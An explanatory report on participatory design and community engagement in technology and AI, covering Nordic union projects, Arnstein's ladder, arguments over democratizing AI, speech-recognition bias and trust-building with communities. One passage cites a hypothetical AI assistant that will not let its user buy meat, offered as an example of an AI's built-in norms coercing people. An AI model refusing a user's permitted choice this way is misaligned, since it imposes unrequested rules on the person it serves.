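# Building technology with the communities it affects: participatory methods and their limits

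## What are participatory and community-engaged methods?

Participatory methods involve the people who will live with a technology in choosing, designing, testing or governing it. Trade unions, city planners and health researchers developed these methods from the 1940s onwards, mostly without reference to one another. Since about 2018, people who build artificial intelligence have also adopted them.

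Writers use the terms "affected community", "participation" and "community engagement" loosely. In this report, an affected community is a group of people who share a place, a language, an identity, a kind of work or a condition, and whose lives a technology changes whether or not they use it. Tenants whose landlord scores applicants with a computer program form an affected community, even if they have never seen the program. Participation is any arrangement by which people outside the development team influence a technology, from answering a survey to owning the project. Community engagement is a narrower term for participation through a lasting relationship with a community and its organisations, such as a tenants' union or a patients' group, rather than through one-time recruitment of individuals.

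Scholars still disagree about what counts as participation. Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, list this among the field's open questions. Billions of people help produce the data behind AI systems, some as paid labellers and others by using websites. Lupetti and colleagues doubt that this counts as participation, because these people have no power over the process and little agency in it.

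Ordinary user testing lies close to that lower edge. A company watches some customers try a product, notes where they get stuck and fixes those places. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider industry practice, user-centred design, as bringing in end users when designers look for needs and again when they assess ideas. The designers make the decisions. Participation is open to people who will never use the product, and it lets those who take part change more. Critics speak of "pseudo-participation" where people only pick or rate options that somebody else has fixed. Testing can also fall short as a way of improving products. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues describe working with the first three Danish companies to set up usability laboratories. They concluded that the laboratories had a weak influence on design, partly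 because designers, testers and users did not really work together there.

### Where the methods come from

The design tradition started in Norwegian factories. At its annual meeting in 1970, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the country's largest, resolved to study computers from the workers' side. Its project ran from January 1971 until 1973. Unions and employers had run joint research before, but *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes this as the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without the employers. One of the researchers was Kristen Nygaard, a mathematician who had worked in defence research and helped create Simula, the first object-oriented programming language. The project aimed to gather knowledge in local workplaces so that the union could act on it nationally. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) lists technology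 agreements, textbooks and training programmes among the results. *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) also includes a national agreement that specified the unions' rights to take part in decisions about new workplace technology.

Swedish and Danish researchers followed with their own projects, DEMOS and DUE. They believed that good communication could not resolve the conflict of interest between workers and employers, so they focused on bargaining and education. Bødker (1996) reports in *Creating Conditions for Participation* that DUE offered a one-week course to up to 500 union members a year for about thirteen years.

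Unions could bargain over a machine, but vendors decided which machines existed. So in the UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and a group of computer scientists set out to specify their own tools for page make-up and image processing at newspapers. According to *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011), only about fifteen people took part, funded mostly by the Swedish state, on behalf of unions with some 120,000 members.

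The researchers first tried to discuss the future system using formal diagrams, but the printers found these too abstract to be useful. So the team mocked up the equipment with wooden computer mice, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus and slides of imaginary screens. The printers then laid out pages on it as if it worked. Typographers could demonstrate skills they could not put into words, and the designers could see what the tool had to allow. This is still much of what people mean by participatory design, the tradition in which people who will use a system or be subject to it help design it.

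UTOPIA failed as a product. Liber, the state-owned supplier, built a pilot system that some newspapers tried, but it ran short of capital before it could finish a commercial version. Bødker and colleagues, who were project members, say that the main results were the experience and the methods. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. It is hard to know how much of that to credit to UTOPIA, because the project took place amid strong unions, sympathetic governments and state-owned firms.

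Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who worked in the same tradition, criticize UTOPIA for serving the interests of only one craft. The new machines also put at risk the jobs of the typists who keyed in journalists' copy, most of them women, but the work agreements that the project approved barely reflect their interests. On this view, the project strengthened the position of skilled printers, which did not necessarily make the newspaper more democratic.

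Participatory action research developed separately and was concerned more with knowledge than with tools. *Shared Participatory Research Principles and Methodologies* (Wallerstein, Giatti and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two traditions. In the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, the social psychologist Kurt Lewin had teams inside organisations act, reflect on the outcome and act again to improve how their institutions worked. The other tradition emerged in Latin America, Asia and Africa in the 1970s and was openly political. Its best-known figure, the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, had organised literacy circles among the poor of north-eastern Brazil until the military coup of 1964, when the new regime arrested him, and he then spent sixteen years in exile. Freire's method starts with listening to what a community regards as its problems. People then discuss how those problems arise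 from the conditions they live in, act to change the conditions, reflect on the results, and begin again.

American public health adopted this southern tradition in the 1990s under the name community-based participatory research, in which community members share in choosing the question, collecting the data and deciding how to use the results. Israel, Parker and colleagues (2005), in *Community-Based Participatory Research*, set out nine principles, including building on the community's existing strengths, sharing power in every phase, and committing for the long term. They present these as an ideal and expect each partnership to decide on its own principles. In a study of childhood asthma in Detroit, seven community organisations sat on the steering committee with the universities and health services. The committee helped to define the research questions, design the surveys, hire key staff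 and interpret the findings. The community need not be a neighbourhood, and for a research centre in New Jersey it was the families and organisations concerned with autism across four states.

The slogan people now quote most often in this field, "nothing about us without us," came from the disability movement. Charlton (1998), in *Nothing About Us Without Us*, reports first hearing it in South Africa in 1993 from Michael Masutha and William Rowland, two leaders of Disabled People South Africa, who had heard it from an Eastern European speaker at an international disability rights conference. The phrase is much older in Central Europe, where a Latin version gave its name to the Polish law of 1505 that moved authority from the king to parliament. The slogan sets a stricter standard than most projects do, because it allows no decision without the participation of the people concerned.

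### Arnstein's ladder

By the late 1960s, American cities were setting up boards and hearings to comply with federal anti-poverty law, which called for the "maximum feasible participation" of the poor. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the federal housing department on citizen participation, thought most of this was a sham. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) defines participation as citizen power, meaning a redistribution of power that lets people now excluded from politics and the economy help set goals, allocate money and run programmes. She ranks eight kinds of official practice by how much power citizens have over the result.

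| Band | Rungs, from the bottom up | What citizens get |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | 1. Manipulation, 2. Therapy | Officials "educate" or "cure" them |
| Tokenism | 3. Informing, 4. Consultation, 5. Placation | A hearing, and at best a seat from which to advise |
| Citizen power | 6. Partnership, 7. Delegated power, 8. Citizen control | A negotiated share of decisions, a majority, or full charge |

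Arnstein's essay is angry, and her examples show why. In Pennsylvania, a hospital doctor sent a father home with a seriously ill baby, who died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child-care classes instead of investigating the hospital. Arnstein classes this as therapy, the second rung of her ladder. In a half-black, half-white neighbourhood of Providence, Rhode Island, a plan put four small playgrounds in the white district and two in the black one. An official answered objections with a long technical speech about costs per square foot, and the residents' representatives gave in. Arnstein classes this as informing.

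Participation in New Haven, Connecticut, covered most rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Officials called about 300 residents to a meeting on a grant proposal the residents had not helped write, and asked for a show of hands on whether they wanted a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. Such meetings led residents to demand control, and a neighbourhood corporation eventually held eleven of the twenty-one seats on the programme's board and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, which let it hire its own planners. Arnstein classes this as delegated power rather than citizen control because the city council kept a final veto.

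In the first round of Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, Arnstein found significant power-sharing in only about fifteen of seventy-five cities, and in all but one of those it followed angry demands from residents. She also lists what her ladder leaves out. Neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs, and the same act, such as hiring local people, can happen on any rung for good or bad reasons. She takes seriously the objections to community control, including that it costs more and that residents may win control of a programme without enough money to make it succeed.

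### Four questions and four modes

The ladder is about governments and citizens. To study participation in AI, Delgado and colleagues compared nine traditions of participation, from participatory design to the mathematics of voting, and identified four questions that each tradition addresses in some way.

Some people want participation because they expect a better result, which can mean a system that suits people's needs or merely one that brings its makers more profit or legitimacy. Others hold that including the people affected is right in itself.

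In methods that add up preferences, experts usually write the options beforehand and participants rank them, so any wish outside the list goes unrecorded. In participatory design, working out what is open to change is often central to the process.

Participatory methods differ in whom they involve. Organisers of citizens' deliberation draw a random sample to reflect the whole population, while participatory designers often seek out marginalised people.

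Participation can take several forms. A poll records what people think now. A deliberation gives them evidence and time, on the theory that they may change their minds. A design workshop has them make things.

Four modes of participation apply across these questions: consult, include, collaborate and own. They differ in how much say participants have. For example, suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that books appointments by text message. The people it affects include patients, relatives who book for a patient, patients who cannot text, and the receptionists.

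If the clinic consults patients, it has already chosen the product. It sends them a questionnaire asking them to rank features such as reminders, evening service or a second language, and staff decide after reading the replies.

If a clinic includes patients and staff in designing a chatbot, a dozen patients and two receptionists might meet on three evenings. They might consider whether the chatbot should ask why someone needs an appointment, which would help spot urgent cases but may be too private for a text message. After hearing from a nurse and a privacy lawyer, the group may reach a conclusion nobody expected, though the clinic still decided which choices they would consider.

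To collaborate, the same people would work with the developers to write the conversations, including the rule for when a human takes over. Together they might produce two or three working designs, and the clinic would choose one of them.

In the last mode, the patients' association owns the project. Its members choose how to make decisions, and they may conclude that the clinic needs another receptionist rather than a chatbot. If they want a chatbot, they hire the developer and set the terms.

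Patients might use the same chatbot in all four cases, but the cases differ in whether anyone outside the clinic could have changed it. A single project can also mix the modes, for instance when patients write the conversations with the developers but management alone decides what happens to the receptionists' jobs. Delgado and colleagues therefore advise against judging a project by its mode alone. They offer the scheme as a description and do not claim that every project should aim at ownership, whereas Arnstein treats a low rung as a failure. Their scale also begins at consulting, so it leaves out her bottom two rungs, where officials only stage participation. When they sorted 80 published AI projects on the scale, most came out near the consulting end.

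### The stages of an AI system

How much people can change also depends on when they join the project. Developers typically build and run an AI system in stages, and each stage involves decisions that patients at the invented clinic might want to influence.

| Stage | What happens | What patients might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | The clinic decides what the system is for | Whether a chatbot is the answer to long phone queues |
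| Data collection | Developers gather examples to learn from | Whether they may use patients' old messages |
| Labelling | People mark each example with the right answer | Which messages count as urgent |
| Training | A computer adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples | Which error is worse, a missed emergency or a false alarm |
| Testing | Developers try the model on new cases | Which languages and spellings the tests must cover |
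| Deployment | The clinic puts the system to use and watches it | Who can still reach a person by phone |
| Withdrawal | The clinic switches the system off | Which failures should end it, and who can say so |

Decisions made at early stages constrain later ones. Patients who first hear of the chatbot during testing can report that it misreads their spelling, but by then the clinic has signed a contract and stopped asking whether it needs a chatbot. Taking part in a stage does not guarantee influence over it either. Patients who label data may be doing badly paid piecework to somebody else's instructions, or they may be deciding what counts as an emergency.

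Most clinics would no longer go through the whole sequence themselves. They would start from a general-purpose model, which is a large AI model that a company has trained on broad data, such as much of the public internet, and that others adapt to many uses. Researchers often call this a foundation model. The developer carries out the first five stages before the clinic is involved, and without any particular clinic in mind. The clinic then adapts the model with its own instructions and examples, and carries out its own stages.

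In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) note that training a general-purpose model can cost more than a billion dollars, and they see no realistic way for a community-based process to overcome that barrier. They therefore aim participatory design mainly at the systems people build on top of these models, where local knowledge can still shape the data and the rules of use. At the clinic, patients could decide when the chatbot must hand over to a nurse, but they would have no say in which texts the company used to train the underlying model.

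## Why do researchers want affected people involved?

Supporters of participation argue that it makes technology better, that developers owe it to the people they affect, or that it shifts power towards the people the technology harms. These reasons lead to different obligations. A clinic that involves patients only to improve its chatbot can stop once it has learned what it needs, or leave them out if it finds a cheaper source of information. If it owes patients a say, it has to involve them even when it doesn't need information from them.

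### The argument from local knowledge

The instrumental argument treats participation as a means to a better system. It has three premises:

1. A system works well only if its builders know certain facts about the people and places it will serve.
2. Affected people know some of these facts, and the builders do not.
3. Involving affected people gets the facts to the builders, who act on them.

Murphy and Taylor (2023) argue in *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* that community-based strategies make AI more effective and less harmful by bringing in local knowledge and control.

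Speech recognition is a good example of what builders can miss. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University ran interviews with Black and white Americans through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes the average word error rates they found, which were 35 wrong, missing or added words for every hundred spoken by Black speakers and 19 for every hundred spoken by white speakers. The gap was equally large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so differences in wording could not explain it. The researchers traced it to the acoustic models, the part of the software that interprets sounds.

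Those products are now several years old. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine newer speech models and found that all of them made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. The table gives errors per hundred words for five of the nine, with the 2020 average for comparison.

| System | White speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five commercial systems, 2020 | 19 | 35 |
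| wav2vec2-large | 26.3 | 41.6 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Granite-speech-3.3-8B | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 |

The two studies used different recordings, so the table cannot show how much speech recognition has improved. It does show that a system with a smaller gap between Black and white speakers can make more errors. Whisper-large-v3, from OpenAI, has nearly equal error rates for the two groups. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones, yet it transcribes Black speakers more accurately than Whisper does. Anyone choosing between them has to decide whether a smaller gap or fewer errors matters more, and the people whose speech is transcribed wrongly may have a view on that.

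*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes the racial gap mainly to training recordings, which come disproportionately from white speakers of standard American English. It also reports that systems fail to recognise the habitual "be" of African American English. Any speaker of the dialect could have told the builders that "she be working" means she works regularly, whether or not she is working at the moment.

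A linguist could do so too, which is a problem for the second premise. University researchers measured the 2020 gap with recordings and a formula, and a company could try to narrow it by buying more recordings of Black speakers. Neither step needs participation in any strong sense. Other facts are harder to learn without asking people. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) studied users' experiences of the software's failures and found that these made African American users feel "othered", or marked out as people who do not belong. Error rates don't measure that feeling. Still, the researchers learned about it by studying users, which requires no more participation than the consulting end of the scale. The instrumental argument therefore gives builders a good reason to listen to affected people and a weaker one to let them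 make decisions. Experiments are needed to find out whether involving them improves systems in practice.

### Better for whom?

The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on what makes a system better. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) sort participation in AI by three overlapping aims, only one of which leaves open what a better system would be.

One reason researchers involve affected people is to make a system work better. Participants label, clean or enter data, usually in short tasks with roles the developers have fixed. Their local knowledge can matter a great deal. In one project, researchers hired young people formerly involved in gangs to interpret Twitter posts from that world, which outsiders can easily misread. But people who do this work often never see the whole system and may not know what their answers are for.

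Another aim is to improve the development process. Developers use surveys, focus groups or design sessions to learn what customers need, which can help the company sell a better product and give customers a better one to use. Participants may be able to change the product's goals to some extent, but they cannot question whether it should exist.

Birhane and colleagues call the remaining aim collective exploration. Such a project starts from what a community needs and wants for its future, and its members can abandon the tool if it does not serve them. Taking part is valuable in itself, and any resulting product is secondary. These projects are rare in AI. They take time, money and meetings in person, and they fit badly with a research culture that rewards efficiency, accuracy and beating the previous best result.

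One of their case studies shows why the aim matters. The Data Cards Playbook is a set of activities and templates for documenting datasets so that people other than the makers can understand them. Teams identify who has a stake in a dataset and who will read its documentation, then evaluate and refine the draft. Birhane and colleagues argue that better documentation can lead to more accurate systems, and that the exercise lets people criticise the work, which can build trust. But participants have set tasks and almost no room to renegotiate what the data is for. If someone used a well-documented dataset to build a computer vision system that targets refugees, greater accuracy would make things worse for the refugees.

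The instrumental argument thus needs a fourth premise, that the builders and the affected people want roughly the same thing from the system. This is plausible at the clinic, where everyone wants urgent cases to get through. It is much less plausible for a program that a landlord uses to reject tenants. Tenants who explained their circumstances to its developers might only help it reject people more precisely. Birhane and colleagues note that large American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to raise quality and cut costs, and that this version did not need to benefit participants.

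### Why developers might owe people a say

The normative argument does not depend on quality at all. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, complain that many supporters of participation justify it by its results. If results are all that matters, anyone who finds a better way to get them can drop participation. They want a reason that survives even when involving people improves nothing, and they take it from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

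1. If other people can set the conditions under which you act, and you have no comparable control over them, they dominate you. That is an injustice even if they decide well.
2. Some AI systems set such conditions. Search engines and social media feeds shape what millions of people see, and governments use programs to look for welfare fraud.
3. The people affected have little or no control over those who build and run the systems.
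4. A say that decision-makers take seriously restores some of that control.

So the builders and operators of these systems owe the people affected a say.

The second premise limits the argument to systems that significantly influence people's lives. The clinic's chatbot qualifies if it is the only way to get an appointment, but probably not if patients can just as easily phone. The third premise can fail too. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system ordered by an elected government would not dominate citizens, who had an indirect say in it, though it could still oppress groups that nobody listened to. But elected politicians often don't make this decision. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants developed algorithms at their own discretion.

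They also draw on psychology, where decades of studies have found that people are more satisfied with a decision when they think the process was fair, even if the outcome went against them. People care about "voice", the chance to be heard, and about signs that the decision-maker is willing to consider their needs. In a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People saw it as fairer when they could discuss the division and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer.

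Wielinga and Buijsman suggest that being able to discuss the result and see that no better division was available helped. They admit that the groups may instead have simply satisfied themselves that the algorithm had already found the best division, in which case the outcome mattered after all. In another study they discuss, by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, people rejected decisions made on arbitrary or morally dubious grounds whatever the result. When the grounds were acceptable, people thought a decision more legitimate if it had gone well.

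These studies measure how fair a process seems, not whether it is fair. A company could read Lee's experiment as advice to add a control that most people will never use, to make them accept the result. The argument from domination does not have this weakness, because it depends on whether people have control. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore require that affected groups, especially oppressed ones, have representatives, and that decision-makers give those representatives' views due weight. They also worry about using people's knowledge mainly for someone else's benefit. They recommend paying participants and involving them more in governing AI than in designing it, because design takes more of their labour and is less likely to serve their own ends.

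### Who decides and who bears the harm

The argument from power is that developers choose the problem, the data and the errors they will tolerate, while other people live with the errors. A mistake that makes a patient miss an appointment may not harm the developer, who then has little reason to prevent it. Giving patients some authority over the design lets the people harmed by mistakes take part in the decisions.

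Speech recognition fits this pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed about their risks. It lists the 2020 racial gap in speech recognition errors among the cases that companies did not disclose before or after the incident. Black customers had to put up with the errors, and it took outside researchers to measure them.

Some researchers want affected people involved in order to give them power, which requires more than the other aims do. A good survey might supply local knowledge, and a hearing might give people some voice, but neither obliges the stronger party to do anything it doesn't want to do. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, conclude that participation empowers people only on the top rungs of Arnstein's ladder. They think real control must include the option to refuse a system outright, which organisers often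 leave out.

The stronger party usually convenes the process, pays for it and sets the agenda. Birhane and colleagues give the example of British administrators in tropical Africa in the 1920s, who ruled through local chiefs and used the chiefs' authority to make people obey, so that local participation in government became a means of control. Participation can therefore leave power where it was and make it look more legitimate. The argument from power holds only if participants get some authority they can use against the organiser, which is why Maas and Moreno Inglés go on to discuss regulation and ownership.

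### The case against "democratizing AI"

People use "democratizing AI" to mean several things. In the technology industry it often means giving more people access to AI tools. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* objects that democracy is about much more than access, and that its value lies in free and equal decisions about public matters. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against a different idea, that more people should take a direct part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use.

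His central argument is about whether the benefits of legitimacy are worth the price. As Maas and Moreno Inglés and Wielinga and Buijsman report it, it goes like this:

1. Broad participation costs a lot of money and time, and it may lead to worse decisions.
2. Such costs need a justification. The need for democratic legitimacy can supply one where something coerces people, has a pervasive impact on their lives or involves them in a system of cooperation.
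3. AI does none of these things by itself.

So the call for participation in AI rests on weak grounds.

The third premise is surprising. Suppose a tax office uses a program to choose whom to audit. The program doesn't force anyone to do anything. The office does, and it had that power before it bought the program. The consequences for taxpayers also come from the office and the laws behind it, so citizens who want more control over audits should seek more control over the office.

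Himmelreich has four further objections. Participation duplicates institutions that already govern AI, such as legislatures and regulators. Its demands on people's resources create injustice, because the most marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital". It is morally short-sighted, since the public overlooks things too. And it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it, because a majority might be happy with a hiring program that discriminates against a minority.

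The last two objections also count against the instrumental argument, because if they are right, more participation does not reliably lead to fairer systems. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that participation is likely to help when it effectively represents oppressed groups. That seems right, but involving more people does not guarantee effective representation.

Himmelreich would democratize the administrative and executive bodies that make collective decisions, rather than have more people take part in decisions about AI. Others who want AI to be democratically legitimate share his concern about broad participation. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* warns that it could be costly and cumbersome and burden citizens heavily, and proposes indirect democratic oversight. Even Birhane and colleagues, who want more participation, say that consultations convened by private companies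 cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state enforces the law by coercion.

### Can people opt out of AI?

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply to Himmelreich. They accept that participation is expensive and that a single AI application may create no new coercion on its own, and they want only representative groups involved, not everybody. But medicine, finance and the courts have all built AI into their work, and Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of it. A patient can refuse to buy a smart speaker much more easily than they can refuse software that a health service has adopted. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, have already tested speech recognition for such use on conversations between home-care nurses and their Black and white patients.

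The claim that people cannot opt out is largely true of core services, but it is not enough to support Maas and Moreno Inglés's case for participation. They acknowledge that they are using "coercion" in a broader sense than usual. Himmelreich could grant that nobody can avoid AI and point out that nobody can avoid the electricity grid either. Governments regulate the grid, and few people think customers should help design the transformers. If people cannot escape a system, that is a good reason for some kind of public control over it, but the control need not take the form of participation.

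*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the argument that alignment, the work of making AI act on chosen values, should be under democratic control because AI can coerce people. It gives the example of an AI assistant that will not let its user buy meat. Anyone making this argument has to show four things: that an AI's built-in norms can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that leaving the decision to experts could not prevent the wrong. The opt-out argument mainly supports the first claim and does almost nothing to support the last, which is the one supporters and opponents of participation mainly disagree about.

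Maas and Moreno Inglés's second reply is better. They argue that Himmelreich treats AI as separate from society, when designers build values into it. Someone has to decide what counts as a "fair" system, and that choice affects particular groups wherever the system runs. In the tax example, the office could already audit people before it bought the program, but the program's designers may have decided who gets wrongly audited.

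Wielinga and Buijsman also argue that social networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms, so it is hard to blame their impact on an older institution. They add that laws leave many choices open. A law requiring AI systems to put a recognisable watermark on whatever they generate, for example, would not show that the public had decided to let companies replace their translators with AI. Together these points refute the claim that AI has no impact of its own and seriously weaken the claim that existing law makes participation redundant.

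They still leave Himmelreich with a reasonable position. A regulator could settle the open choices if it listened to translators, taxpayers and patients. The two sides differ little on public bodies, since a tax office that gave taxpayers a real voice in its use of algorithms would satisfy much of what each side wants. They differ more on private companies, because voters have some influence over a tax office but much less over the daily design decisions of a search engine. More democratic public agencies would change that only if the agencies had authority over those decisions.

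The objection that participation takes too much time and money also depends on how much participation somebody is proposing. It is a good reason not to involve everyone in every decision about AI, or the whole town in the clinic's decision. But it is a poor reason to leave out the clinic's patients, because a chatbot that turned away urgent cases would do far more harm than asking a dozen patients and two receptionists to give up three evenings. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but they warn against dismissing it too early on arguments that only seem plausible.

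## How is trust built with a community?

The clinic can invite a dozen patients to three evening meetings, but they have little reason to come unless they believe that somebody will listen. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) describe trust as a relationship that people build over time and can withdraw. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that holds that people become persons through their relationships with others. They contrast this with the view, common among regulators, that trustworthiness is a property of a system, which an auditor can check by measuring things like fairness and robustness. They also accept that mistrust can be a legitimate response to injustice, so an outsider who meets it should find out what caused it before trying to overcome it.

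In one Chicago neighbourhood, the causes of distrust went back decades. *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design* (Harrington, Erete and Piper, 2019) reports on two sets of design workshops in the city. In the first, thirteen Black residents of a senior centre, aged 65 to 79 and living on less than $20,000 a year, met researchers from Northwestern University for five weeks to discuss health. One remembered when Northwestern would use Black people for studies while they couldn't get medical help there. Another complained that researchers bring surveys and "we never know what they do with it". Residents had also experienced what Harrington and colleagues call research abandonment, in which a team collects its data and never gets in touch again.

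Researchers who got past such suspicion agree on most of the steps for building trust. But nearly all the evidence comes from researchers describing projects that got started, and it rarely includes the communities that sent researchers away.

### Entry through a trusted intermediary

A developer who knows nobody in a community usually starts with an organisation that does, such as a patients' group or a church. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 AI projects found their participants and interviewed five researchers who had worked on such projects. Researchers usually did the recruiting, most often through organisations. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. Writing to strangers worked less well. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a collaboration. Another interviewee said that an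 unexpected offer to pay for an organisation's views can come across as "weird marketing research".

An intermediary can also do work that the developers could not do themselves. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2026), Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers between March and August 2025 about AI projects for poor or underserved communities. One researcher had developed an algorithm for HIV prevention at drop-in centres. A team of social work researchers who had worked with those centres for years recruited the participants, ran the sessions at the centres and paid for the labour from its own funds.

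Online communities have intermediaries too. Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Individual*, held nine workshops with 64 people from four of them: Wikipedia; CaringBridge, where patients and carers post health updates; InTheRooms, for people recovering from addiction; and r/AskHistorians, a Reddit question-and-answer forum. In each, members left dealings with researchers to one or a few organisers, whom Zent and colleagues call guardians. Members trusted guardians because they see more of the community than anyone else and are better at spotting the risks of a study. But most guardians have other duties, and requests from researchers quickly use up the time they can spare.

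Relying on intermediaries has drawbacks. Newcomers to the field may not know any, and people who do tend to hear from the same contacts repeatedly. One of Kim's interviewees kept making cold calls for that reason, although asking friends would have been easier. Intermediaries may also have power over the people they introduce. At the Chicago senior centre, the researchers planned the workshops with the staff member who coordinated residents' services. Some residents feared that the management would refuse to renew their leases if they complained about problems such as mould in the carpets, and at first they saw the researchers as allies of the management. Arriving through the centre's staff may have strengthened that impression.

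### Service before asking for anything

Even after an introduction, people may still doubt why outsiders have come. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of how cancer specialists in a North American hospital system used an AI program that drafts radiation treatment plans. Radiation oncologists have little spare time, and payment means little to them. Many saw AI as a colonising force that would sideline or replace them, and they saw the researchers as its representatives. So the team spent months advising on AI projects without expecting anything in return.

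In the end 42 people took part, including 15 radiation oncologists, more than in many published studies of the field. They also spoke frankly. Although the program was a success by the usual measures, making planning 15% faster, one specialist told the researchers "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Doctors would probably not have said this to people they saw as salesmen for the software.

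Part of the Chicago team did something similar at the senior centre, handing out food and going to community meetings for several months before proposing any research.

Neither team compared its approach with one that skipped the service, so nobody knows how much of the trust came from it. Service also takes a lot of time. Majumdar's interviewees pointed out that a doctoral student who spends months on fieldwork competes with others who publish three papers a year. Service creates obligations too. In the second Chicago project, residents came to ask the lead researcher for campus tours, talks at a church and help at an understaffed food pantry. Researchers who give such help usually hope it will lead to a study, and the people receiving it can't easily tell whether it depends on their cooperation until they refuse a request.

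### Agreeing on the question together

In the second Chicago project, researchers studied what kept lower-income Black and Latino residents out of decisions about city technology. Before holding any workshops, the researchers met with community leaders for several months. Together they wrote an agenda that set out the research questions, the methods and what each side would receive at the end. Community leaders then ran about half of the discussion groups.

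Projects that skip this stage can solve a problem that nobody has. One of Majumdar's interviewees visited a wildlife organisation where a senior official loved the idea of using AI. The rangers said they needed better shoes and better guns, because the poachers were better armed. Another interviewee described the same failure happening more slowly. In early meetings, the researchers and their partner settle on a problem that the researchers can solve but that is marginal to the partner's work, so the partner has no reason to spend staff time on it.

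Sometimes an organiser holds meetings mainly to get approval for important decisions it has already made. Arnstein reported that such meetings in New Haven led residents to demand control. The clinic would run the same risk if it signed the contract for its chatbot and then asked patients whether they wanted one.

Even willing partners find it hard to agree on a research question. One interviewee told Majumdar and colleagues that the partner doesn't know what AI can do and so doesn't know what to ask for, while the researchers don't know enough about the partner's work to suggest anything. Community members also disagree among themselves. At an InTheRooms workshop, a new member proposed a study that would check, before people joined a meeting, whether they really wanted to stop drinking. Other members objected that this misread a basic principle of such groups and would drive newcomers away.

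Researchers can lose the goodwill they have earned through the methods they use. At the senior centre they handed out markers, coloured pencils and sketching paper and asked people to come up with ideas, however unrealistic. Residents found this insulting, and one compared it to "an elementary school activity". They also thought it pointless, because money and access to services limited everything they could do about their health, and imagining those limits away brought them no closer to a solution. Some instead drafted a petition asking the housing authorities for better living conditions. Harrington and colleagues conclude that brainstorming without constraints is a privilege of people who have not spent their lives short of resources.

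That conclusion rests on two small projects in one city and does not apply to every workshop. The same residents enjoyed making collages from local magazines and said that helping to shape the sessions gave them a sense of ownership. The printers in the UTOPIA project were content to work with cardboard and wood, but they were laying out newspaper pages, which was their trade. The residents in Chicago could not see what the drawing was for.

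Partners also have to maintain the agreement they make at the start. One researcher Kim interviewed worked with a nonprofit whose chief executive was enthusiastic at first, but the partnership collapsed just before the algorithm went into use. The researcher later thought the nonprofit's staff should have attended far more meetings, including the technical ones.

One way to keep people involved is a community advisory board, a group of community members that meets throughout a project to comment on the work. A board for a health app for transgender people might include trans adults, the parents of trans children, and doctors. In *Community Advisory Boards as a Form of Community-Engaged Research*, Vance, Venegas and Sevelius (2024) draw on their own experience of such boards in research with gender-diverse young people, who face heavy stigma. They argue that researchers should work with these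 young people and their caregivers to decide which problems matter most. They found that the boards needed extra resources but greatly enriched the research and made it more relevant to the community, though they were judging boards they had chosen to have. Unless researchers commit to following some of its advice, a board that can only advise gives its members what Arnstein called placation, a seat but no power over decisions.

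### Written terms on data, control and credit

People who share information need to know who will see it. When the cancer specialists wanted more insight into the program's suggestions, Ehsan and colleagues added a display showing who had changed each treatment plan, when and why. Because managers could have used this record to monitor staff, the team let only clinicians see it, allowed them to hide their names, and kept the data separate from performance measures. The clinicians judged this "safe enough". The Chicago residents needed a similar assurance that nothing they said about the building would reach the people who made decisions about their leases.

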